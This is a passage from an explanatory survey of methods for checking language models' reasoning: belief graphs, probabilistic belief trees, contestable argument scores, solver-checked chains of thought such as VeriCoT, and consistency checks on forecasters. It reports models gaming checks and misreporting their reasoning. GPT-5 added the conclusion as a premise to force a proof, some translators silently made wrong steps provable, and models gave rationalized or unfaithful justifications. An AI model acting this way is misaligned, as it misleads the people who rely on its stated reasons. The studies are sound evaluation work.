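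In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked what heating ice does. It believed that heating ice makes it melt, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that these two facts imply that heating ice will leave a puddle. Yet it rated "heating ice will leave a puddle" as false, so the rating didn't follow from these beliefs. The solver changed the rating to true, which means the beliefs explain only the corrected rating.

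The model's direct rating of each option also stays in the graph, with its own penalty. The final answer therefore depends partly on a confidence that the graph doesn't explain. In the bridge case, a budget shortfall could raise the system's confidence that the inspection can wait, while the graph would list only lighter traffic and lower loads as reasons. Testing whether those reasons caused the answer requires changing them and checking whether the answer changes.

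### Replacing labels with probabilities

Weighted MaxSAT mostly treats a model's confidences as accurate, which is why the overconfident belief about spiders did so much damage. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead treats each confidence as noisy evidence. The method starts with a statement to be checked and prompts the model to build a tree of related statements by splitting the original into parts, giving premises for and against it, or correcting it. It then calculates the probability that the original is true, given the model's confidence in every statement in the tree.

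The researchers used 120 labelled examples from a set of generated biographies to measure how well the model's confidence indicated whether a statement was true. The model gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 65% of the true statements and 32% of the false ones, so true statements were only about twice as likely as false ones to receive very high confidence. It gave a confidence below 0.2 to 12% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones.

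The paper's example is the claim that a star's mass and energy determine its temperature. The claim is labelled true in the paper, but a model might give it a confidence of only 0.1. If the odds start even, the figures above put the probability that it is true at 0.12/(0.12 + 0.30), or 0.29. Suppose the model also gives a confidence of 0.95 to a statement that the original implies. If the original is true, the implied statement is also true, and the probability of a confidence that high is 0.65. If the original is false, the method assumes that the implied statement is equally likely to be true or false, so the probability is the average of 0.65 and 0.32, or 0.485. The odds that the original is true rise by a factor of 0.65/0.485, or 1.34. A confidence of 0.1 in a statement that contradicts the original raises them by a further factor of 1.43. These two statements raise the probability from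 0.29 to 0.43, and another two like them would raise it to 0.59.

Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the model's errors are independent, unlike those of the two witnesses who repeated the same rumour. If one misconception about stars affects all five answers, the method counts it five times.

Hou and colleagues tested how well the method detects false statements by measuring how often it rated a randomly chosen false statement as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. With GPT-3.5-turbo on a set of science questions, the figure was 79.1%, compared with 75.5% for asking the model how confident it was. On a second set, the figures were 79.4% and 76.0%. On the generated biographies, the method scored 80.7%, below the 82.6% for SelfCheckGPT, which samples further responses from the model and looks for contradictions with the original. The gains over asking the model directly are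 modest, and the method requires many extra queries.

### Arguments that a user can contest

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that weighs conflicting statements instead of removing them. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. In a deeper version, each of those arguments has its own supporting and opposing arguments. The system then uses a fixed formula to calculate the claim's strength, and calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

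Let *b* be the claim's starting score, *s* the strength of the support and *a* the strength of the attack. If the support is stronger, the final score is

*b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*)

and otherwise it is

*b* − *b*(*a* − *s*)

Suppose an engineer asks such a system whether the claim "the inspection can safely wait" is true. The supporting argument, that a new bypass has drawn most of the lorries away, has a strength of 0.8. The attacking argument, that steel of this age can crack under light loads, has a strength of 0.6. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the system classifies it as true. The engineer knows that the bypass hasn't opened yet and lowers the supporting argument's strength to 0.2. The score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, and the system now classifies the claim as false. In an example from the paper, lowering the strength of a badly reasoned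 attack from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the system's answer from "false" to "true".

Freedman and colleagues proved that, under this formula, a claim's score never rises when a user weakens a supporting argument and never falls when a user weakens an attacking one. The proof doesn't address whether the user is right to make the change. The formula also doesn't account for overlap between arguments on the same side. Two supporting arguments of strength 0.5 combine to 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, even if one merely rewords the other.

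Telling a chatbot that one of its reasons is wrong offers no such guarantee. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open-weight models to choose a candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. All the models chose correctly. The researchers then withdrew the priority. In cases where the same candidate also had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, accuracy fell to 46.7%. When the right answer did change, accuracy was 93.1%. The models often gave up a correct answer along with one of its reasons, even though another good reason remained. (Writing out a short chain of thought raised the 46.7% to 74.5%.)

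Correcting one argument graph affects only one claim. The 2026 paper *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* calls this local contestability. The engineer who corrects the date of the bypass for one bridge would have to correct it again for the next bridge.

The formula can start a claim at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it, and comparing the two shows how much the arguments contribute to the answer. On medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when Freedman and colleagues asked it directly. The argumentative version was right at best 83% of the time when it started from the model's own confidence, and at best 76% from a neutral start. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy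 on claims based on common misconceptions rose from about 75% with a neutral start to 82% with its own confidence. A good part of the accuracy therefore comes from the model's initial confidence, which the arguments don't explain, much as in REFLEX.

A test with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was less favourable to the argumentative method. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) used six sets of debates and discussions, where the task was to predict outcomes such as which side won. Asking the model directly gave 74.4% accuracy, while the argumentative method with a neutral start gave 65.7%, and 64.6% with a second layer of arguments.

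The paper's own version, Qnt-Arg, bases its arguments on what the speakers in the debate said and starts from the confidence of a second model built to choose between fixed options. Qnt-Arg scored 78.4%, but the second model scored 77.0% without arguments. When Qnt-Arg started from a neutral value instead, it scored 74.75%. The arguments helped most when the second model was unsure. When its confidence was at least 0.8, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

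### Conflicts among many claims

These methods need a person or model to state how claims bear on one another. Comparing claims two at a time isn't enough, because three claims can conflict even when any two are compatible, as Ruth's did about Dale, the rain and the alarm. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a language model, without explicit rules, to judge whether a whole group of claims is consistent. If it isn't, the paper's system, QXR, repeatedly divides the group and checks the parts until it finds a set of conflicting claims that would become consistent if any one were removed. It then deletes a small number of claims to resolve every conflict it has found.

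The alternative is to give a model all the claims at once and ask for the largest consistent subset, but models tend to delete too many claims. On sets of about 28 claims with two to six planted contradictions, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the claims it should have kept, and QXR raised this to 97%. On another dataset, QXR lowered the figure from 98% to 96%. The contradictions in the first dataset were all between pairs of claims, so that result doesn't show how well QXR handles conflicts among three or more claims, like the one about Dale and the rain.

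It also doesn't show that the surviving claims are true. He and colleagues accept any of the smallest deletions that restore consistency, so removing the true half of a contradictory pair can score as well as removing the false half. They warn against equating consistency with truth and suggest, as an extension, a lower penalty for deleting claims from less reliable sources.

Han and colleagues tried something similar with evidence from web searches. Their second method, Qlt-Arg, gives each passage a credibility score, and when two passages conflict, the more credible one counts against the other. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn, but the body of the same report attributed the tear to vomiting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered yes when given only the passages. With the credibility scores and a list of the passages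 that remained after the conflicts were resolved, it correctly answered no.

This raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3% on questions chosen for their conflicting evidence, with ten passages each. It lowered accuracy slightly on two other datasets, where most questions had no conflict to resolve. Using it only when at least one passage was rejected in favor of a more credible one raised accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. The credibility scores came from another AI model, though, so a true passage can still be rejected in favor of one that this model wrongly scores as more credible.

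## How is each step of an argument checked by a logic solver?

A belief graph can show that a model's statements contradict one another, but an argument can be free of contradictions and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow. Checking an argument therefore requires checking whether each step follows from what came before. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) does this for chains of thought in ordinary English. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, and a solver then checks it. First-order logic is a formal language with symbols for objects, their properties and relations, and words such as "not", "if", "every" and "some".

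A step follows from earlier statements if it is impossible for those statements to be true and the step false. To test this, the solver adds the negation of the step to the earlier statements and searches for a way to make them all true together. If there is none, the step follows. VeriCoT uses an SMT solver. According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), these solvers typically combine one component for logical structure with another for a particular subject, such as arithmetic. This lets them handle dates and ages as well as "and" and "not".

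### Charlie's benefits claim

The paper's main example is the question of whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. A document states that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent.

The first step of the chain of thought repeats the facts about Charlie, and VeriCoT finds a premise in the question that supports it. The second step is that Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023, which the model translates as

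age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

The solver first tests whether this step contradicts anything already established and finds that it doesn't. It then tests whether the step follows from the earlier statements and finds that it doesn't, because nothing so far connects birth years with ages. VeriCoT therefore prompts the model for a missing premise. The model supplies the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The solver confirms that this premise is consistent with the earlier statements and that the step now follows, since 2023 − 2005 = 18.

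The third step is a rule that a child aged 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. The document's rule covers everyone under 21, so it implies this narrower one. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then follows without any new premise. In an optional last stage, a language model checks whether the document supports the premises taken from it and whether the common-sense premises are acceptable.

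If the last step had been that Charlie does not qualify, VeriCoT would report a contradiction, because the solver can derive that he does. Another faulty step in the paper, "Charlie is at most 15", is unsupported but does not contradict the earlier statements. Anyone who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so the statements could all be true. Feng and colleagues write that this step would also count as a contradiction, but by their own definitions it shouldn't.

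### How a step can fail

VeriCoT has three labels for a faulty step. A step is a contradiction if the established statements imply its negation, ungrounded if VeriCoT can't find consistent premises that make it follow, and untranslatable if the model can't express it in the logic the solver accepts. Ungrounded steps were the most common. The paper's real examples of each show that a failed step doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

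The ungrounded case comes from a puzzle about animals. The argument's conclusion, that the mouse visits the rabbit, was correct. The argument also included a remark that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of eating in the story. This was false, because the rabbit eats the dog, but the conclusion didn't depend on it.

The contradiction is more serious. An argument about drug delivery stated that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), then concluded that large therapeutic molecules could pass through them. But the model had supplied the common-sense premise that these large molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, which means they would not fit.

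The untranslatable step was a caveat in a tax-law argument that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's logic cannot express that something might be true. After feedback about the failure, the model deleted the caveat, and the argument passed. In the bridge case, "the inspection can probably wait" would fail for the same reason. Removing "probably" would make the sentence translatable, though a reader might well prefer to keep the word.

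### Are the arguments that pass usually right?

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter contains questions about small collections of invented facts and rules. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, along with abstracts of research papers. SARA covers how tax law applies to particular cases.

| Test set | Questions | Arguments that passed | Right, all arguments | Right, passed | Right, failed |
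|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other figures. On ProofWriter, 42.5% of all arguments both passed and gave the right answer. Since 75.8% gave the right answer overall, 33.3% were right but failed. In total, 54.8% failed, so 61% of the failed arguments (33.3/54.8) gave the right answer.

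On ProofWriter, passing the check is quite informative. About 6% of the arguments that passed were wrong, compared with 39% of those that failed. On BioASQ, the check hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The gap was four points and only about 86 arguments passed, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap on the tax-law questions was larger, but only about 56 arguments passed, so it could also be due to chance.

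The difference probably arises because the right answer in ProofWriter depends only on what follows from the given facts and rules. A valid argument that uses only those facts and rules can't reach a wrong answer. A bad translation or an added premise can still cause errors, but both are less likely because the rules are short and simple ("If something is big then it visits the rabbit").

In biomedicine the right answer depends on how bodies work, and the abstracts are only evidence about that. It takes judgement to decide whether a few experiments show that a channel is usable for drug delivery, so a correct answer may have no strict logical argument behind it. A valid argument can also start from a misreading of an abstract. Tax law is in between, because a statute is a set of rules but someone has to decide how its terms apply to the facts.

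VeriCoT can also return its error reports to the model and ask for a revised argument. This raised the pass rates to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA, but overall accuracy barely changed. It fell from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rose by about a point on the other two.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step while the model is still writing the argument. When a step scores too low, the model rewrites it before continuing, so that later steps don't build on a bad one. This helped some models a great deal. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 54.3% to 79.9%. Other models produced better arguments without getting more answers right. On FOLIO, another set of logic problems, the share of Gemini 2.5's steps that the solver couldn't verify fell from 76% to 28%, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.6%.

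GPT-5-nano got every ProofWriter question right without any help, although about a quarter of its steps did not pass the solver. With a model that accurate, a failed step says nothing about whether the answer is wrong. (It may still matter to someone who needs the argument itself to be sound, as a court would.)

### What a valid argument establishes

If a formal argument is valid, its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. Validity doesn't show that the premises are true or, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, that the formulas mean the same as the original sentences. It also doesn't show that the argument is faithful, since a post-hoc explanation can be valid too.

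The advice about the county's bridge shows how much this check depends on the premises. "Traffic has fallen and loads have fallen, so the inspection can wait" isn't valid, because a crack can grow under light loads. To make it valid, a system like VeriCoT would have to add a premise like "if the loads on a bridge have fallen, its inspection can wait two years". The argument then passes, but the new premise is as doubtful as the original inference was. The engineer can now see the assumption and reject it, which is useful, but the solver has provided no evidence for it.

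A valid argument also stays valid no matter what else we learn. If last week's site visit found a crack and the model left that out, the solver would still pass the argument, because it only checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises it is given. An engineer who knew about the crack would withdraw the recommendation. Checking each step for validity therefore can't show that a model has left out unfavourable evidence.

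### When the translation is wrong

Translation is a weak point because the solver checks only the formulas, not the original English. A mistranslation can cause a sound step to fail or, worse, a faulty step to pass.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured both. They took 12,784 mathematical steps from solutions that experts had marked as error-free, altered each step to make it wrong, and gave both versions to eight translation systems. A separate program then tried to prove or refute each result. Many systems turned wrong steps into provable statements, which the paper calls silent correction. One step assumed that 3^*x* = 5, and the researchers made it wrong by changing 45 to 51. The translation by a system called Kimina defined *x* as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the premise could not be true, and this made any conclusion provable.

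Of the four systems built specially for translation, the one that translated correct steps best also made silent corrections most often on the harder problems, probably because developers train such systems to produce provable statements. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 made silent corrections less often. This is encouraging for systems like VeriCoT, which use general models, although the test covers only mathematics.

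Changing a single word in translation can lead to a valid proof of a wrong answer. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) describes a problem about a design by Max, meaning one that Max created. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 translated this as a design that Max adores, and gave the wrong answer with a valid proof. A second language model acting as judge didn't notice the change.

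One remedy is to leave less to translate. In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model solve grid puzzles, in which clues determine who owns which pet or drinks which drink. The model makes one claim at a time in a fixed format (a person, an attribute and a value), which a simple program can read without interpreting any English. The program keeps a table of the values still possible for each person. If Alice has the cat, for example, it crosses the cat off for everyone else. It rejects any claim that the table rules out.

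On 35 published puzzles, Claude Haiku solved none with an ordinary chain of thought, 28 with SymStep, and 34 when SymStep also gave hints about what to work out next. The zero may be unreliable, because on other puzzles the researchers traced zero scores for the larger Claude Sonnet to software that failed to read its wordier answers. Checking wasn't the main reason for the gain. In a separate test on six puzzles, hints alone led to the right solution every time, and checking alone did 72% of the time. Without hints, the model tended to get stuck rather than contradict itself.

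SymStep checks that claims are consistent but doesn't check whether they follow from the clues. If the model makes up a claim that happens to fit the table, the program accepts it. The fixed format also suits puzzles much better than open questions. "The last inspection found no cracks" would fit it easily, but it has no room for the engineer's reasons for thinking that steel of this age is safe.

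Another remedy is to translate twice. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SymDiag*, translate an argument directly and then again after restating each step more strictly. If the two versions disagree about what a step claims, or if an apparent fault disappears after a harmless rewording, the system blames the translation rather than the reasoning. On 240 arguments that people had checked, SymDiag was better at telling sound arguments from defective ones than any alternative in the study, including a language model acting as judge. Its F1 score was 70.7, so it still made many mistakes. (The paper calls the sound arguments "faithful", but the label means that the answer is right and the steps hold up, not that the steps produced the answer.)

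Repeated auditing raised the share of arguments that got through SymDiag's pipeline without an error from 53.4% to 81.4%. Most of that gain came from repairing formal programs that had syntax errors or wouldn't run. Those faults are easy to detect, unlike a misstatement of what Max did in a program that runs. Comparing two translations can catch a misstatement only if the second translation doesn't repeat it, and since one model produces both, they may agree because they share the same mistake.

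### Where the premises come from

VeriCoT depends heavily on premises that the model supplies. When Feng and colleagues turned off the generation of these premises, pass rates fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Some of these premises are harmless, such as the link between birth years and ages. But the system searches for premises that make a step follow, and a false premise can also make a step follow.

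The extreme case is a premise that states the conclusion. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, three times each. When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, the researchers found no systematic cheating, and the models usually admitted failure rather than force a proof. The results changed when the models had to settle the translation before attempting the proof. GPT-5 then added premises of its own in 107 of 909 runs, often after a first proof had failed. Of the 105 additions the researchers analysed, 59 were the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages exposes these additions. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever added premises, but its errors were in the original translation, so the comparison could not reveal them.

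The judge in VeriCoT is meant to catch bad premises. It accepted between 87% and 96% of the premises taken from the source text, depending on the test set, and between 84% and 93% of the common-sense ones. An argument needs all its premises, and the puzzle about the mouse and the rabbit used five from the text and three from common sense. At the ProofWriter rates, the judge would accept all eight in only about 62% of such arguments if its verdicts are independent. The judge is also a language model, so it may share the misconceptions of the model that wrote the premises.

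*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the source supports a premise before the solver may use it. The model may write only basic facts from the source as premises, and a conclusion can enter only when the solver derives it from a rule. For the bridge, the model could write that the gauges recorded lower loads, but not that the inspection can wait. This prevents it from adding the conclusion as a premise, as GPT-5 did. The system then has the model read the text twice and withholds the answer if the two readings lead to different results.

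In a test on questions about contracts, 252 of a DeepSeek model's wrong answers passed the comparison of two readings. The source check, which compares the premises with the contract, then withheld 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. Since 88.7% of the remaining answers were correct, the check removed only about 3% of the correct answers, compared with a quarter of the wrong ones. With another model, Seed, it withheld just 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. A language model also performs this check, and Li and colleagues warn that it can share the first model's bias. The solver guarantees only that the answer follows from the premises that passed the check.

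Li and colleagues also measured the effects of the solver and the checks separately. On 240 legal questions that required chains of two to four rules, an ordinary chain of thought was right 84.6% of the time. Letting the solver derive the answer from the model's premises raised this to 98.8%. Adding the checks lowered it to 97.1%, counting every withheld answer as an error. The checks are therefore worth having when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. They help least when a model makes the same mistake in both readings. For two models that did this, the full system scored 7.9 points lower than the better of two methods that used no solver.

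Ordinary logic has no place for where a premise came from. Once "loads have fallen" is among the premises, the solver treats it the same way whether it came from a strain gauge or a blog. Šekrst, in *Unjustified untrue "beliefs"*, proposes using justification logic, in which a formula also records the reason for a claim. The formula *t*:*X* means that *t* is a justification for *X*. One basic axiom describes how reasons combine:

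*s*:(*F* → *G*) → (*t*:*F* → [*s*·*t*]:*G*)

If *s* justifies the rule that *F* implies *G*, and *t* justifies *F*, then *s* and *t* applied together justify *G*. Suppose a maintenance manual justifies the rule that an inspection can wait if loads have fallen, and gauge records justify the claim that they have. The conclusion that the inspection can wait then carries the label "manual·gauges". If an engineer later finds that the gauges were faulty, the labels show which conclusions relied on them.

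Some versions of this logic add the axiom *t*:*F* → *F*, which means that anything with a justification is true. That is reasonable for mathematical proofs, but Šekrst points out that it would not work for claims from the internet, because anything justified by a social media post would count as true. The proposal instead ranks sources in five levels, from scientific papers and government pages down to unverified blogs. Šekrst gives sample code for sorting sources but does not test whether the ranking improves answers. Šekrst suggests that two sources of the second rank could together count for nearly as much as one of the first. This repeats Lewis's argument about witnesses, and it fails in the same way if one website copied the other.

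## What do answers to related questions reveal?

A solver that checks one argument can't show whether the same model would argue equally well for the opposite conclusion. Testing that requires another question. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. The model correctly answered no, reasoning that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern Hemisphere. The researchers separately asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model again placed the river in India and the salt flat in Argentina, but it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents and answered no.

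A reader who saw only the argument about continents might well accept it, since it doesn't contradict itself. The problem shows up only when that argument is compared with the one about hemispheres. In 200 attempts at each question, the model answered no 198 times to the question where no was correct and 126 times to the one where it was wrong.

### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 pairs of questions like these from known facts, such as geographic locations and film release dates. The correct answer is yes for one question in each pair and no for the other. They removed ambiguous pairs, then collected ten chains of thought per question from each of 15 models.

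A model might give the same answer to both questions by chance, so a pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that kind had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points. And it had to do worse on the question whose right answer went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
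|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The reasoning models in the last three rows did much better. Their rates are so low that they may not measure unfaithfulness at all, since Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous. Earlier versions of the filter, which let more ambiguous pairs through, gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. The 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just two pairs. That model also declined to commit to an answer at least once on 27% of the questions. When the researchers let it think for much longer, it declined on far fewer questions, and its unfaithfulness rate rose slightly because it sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no.

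Their explanation is that the wording of a question inclines a model towards yes or no, and the model then writes reasons to support that answer. A rival explanation is that the wording affects which facts the model recalls, and that it reasons honestly from those. This can't explain pairs like the river and the salt flat, where the facts stay the same and only the argument changes. In the typical model, such pairs made up 18% of the unfaithful pairs. In another 52%, only the facts changed. For example, a model might give a film different release dates in its two answers.

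Arcuschin and colleagues think these changes in the stated facts also suggest rationalization, because the model gets the fact right for one question and wrong for the other. This doesn't seem decisive, since they selected pairs in which the model did well on one question and badly on the other. The models' internal states are better evidence because they partly encoded the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning began, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

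A model can pass this test without being faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

### Steps that a model rejects when it sees them alone

Related questions can also expose a bad step in an argument whose final answer is right. In another experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues used problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* there are positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that

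2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. It had tried a single example with *n* = 2, found that it didn't work, and then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n* as well. Its answer contained no such examination. When the researchers showed this step to the same model in a new conversation, it said the step was obviously invalid.

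Models' answers to related questions often seem to contradict their stated justifications. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, gave 24 models logic problems and had them write proofs in a very simple formal language so that a program could check every step. Models often wrote an invalid step in a proof but rejected the same inference when shown it alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou propose an Epistemic Stability Index, which measures how well the inferences in a model's proofs agree with its separate judgments about what follows from what. Even the best models were quite unstable by this measure, including some that did well on the individual tasks.

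An engineer could do this without formal language by asking the system, in a new conversation, whether lower loads on a bridge are enough to justify delaying its inspection by two years. If the system says no, its original advice to delay needs another reason. If it says yes, she has learned less, because a misconception about cracks would affect both answers.

### Rules that true answers must obey

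*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* describes the general method behind these tests. The tester finds questions whose true answers must obey some rule, even though nobody knows those answers. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, as with the system that rated a serious fault less likely within two years than within one.

The paper's main test case is chess, where programs play far better than people. Nobody can reliably say whether a program has evaluated a difficult position correctly, but even a beginner knows that some pairs of positions must have the same value. If the board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board doesn't change the position's value. If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change that player's prospects. The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain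 loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Change that should make no difference | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.1 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

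Large errors were rare but did occur. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%.

Leela is still an extremely strong player. A violation proves that the program misjudged a position, but it is little evidence of how often the program is right. To judge that, one also needs to know how common violations are and how hard the tester looked for them. The researchers found up to nine times as many failures when they searched for bad cases as when they tested random positions. Letting Leela examine eight times as many possibilities before rating a position still left between a seventh and a third of the failures.

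The older language models in the study did worse. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. Adding crimes to a suspect's criminal record sometimes made GPT-3.5-turbo more likely to grant bail. This kind of test suits legal decisions because people often disagree about the right decision in a single case but would nearly all agree that an extra felony shouldn't help the suspect.

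### Selling bets to a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that the county's bypass will open by June and 0.5 that it won't. If the forecaster treats these as fair prices for bets that pay £1, a trader can sell the forecaster both bets for a total of £1.10. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the trader pays out £1.00 and keeps 10p whatever happens. (If the probabilities added up to less than 1, the trader would buy both bets instead.)

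A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.9 that the bypass will open on time and 0.1 that it won't is safe from this trader, because the two bets cost exactly £1.00. But if bypasses like this one open on time in only 20% of cases, the coherent forecaster is further from the truth than the incoherent one on both bets. A trader who knew the true figure could make a lot of money from the coherent forecaster, but the test is supposed to work without that knowledge.

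Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the guaranteed profit into a measure of inconsistency. They treat a model's probabilities as prices in a market where each trade moves the price, and calculate the largest profit that a trader could be sure of. If the model gives a probability *p* for an event and *q* against it, this is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

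Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, which gives a result of about 0.01. Any result of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss by 0.1, but their result is about 0.06. The same gap gives a larger result near certainty because a small change in probability there makes a big difference to the odds.

One of the study's ten checks of this kind concerns conditional probabilities. If there is a 0.6 chance that the bypass opens by June, and a 0.5 chance that traffic on the old bridge halves if the bypass opens by then, the chance that both happen must be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

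Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. The questions were about events that took place after the models' training but before the study, so only the researchers knew the outcomes. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, and left out any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50%. In this table, a correlation of 1 would mean that a more consistent forecaster was always more accurate.

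| Check | Correlation on prediction-market questions | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| At least one of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets, but the check in the betting example didn't. On the news questions, forecasters that passed the betting check more often were, if anything, less accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, so the individual figures are uncertain. They also note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' scores on a general academic exam correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.55 and 0.38, so all ten checks combined predicted accuracy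 only slightly better than an exam that doesn't test forecasting.

These correlations compare one forecaster with another, so they might help the county choose between two AI systems, but they don't show which of a system's forecasts are right.

When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to nearly satisfy a given consistency check, the forecasts didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Similarly, REFLEX made beliefs more consistent without making many more answers correct. A forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly, which is a reason for caution about training models on them. That forecaster would fail the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

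### Do newer models' probabilities add up?

Developers usually test a model's probabilities for calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A model can be well calibrated on questions of the form "Is it X?" and still give inconsistent answers to "Is it not X?" Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested for this with 160 short texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels. In one set, a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. They asked ten linked questions about each text, including whether each label applied and whether it did not.

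Researchers compared Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. A model's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out, and by 0.293 when the researchers calculated them from the chances of its next token being "yes" or "no". With the second method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The researchers had turned off Qwen's ability to think before answering, which may have worsened its results. They also mention another study in which GPT-5 passed the negation check almost perfectly.

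Jev erred differently, giving the three labels probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, although exactly one label had to apply. Comparing each statement only with its negation would have understated the problem, and measuring only calibration might have missed it.

### Asking the same question again

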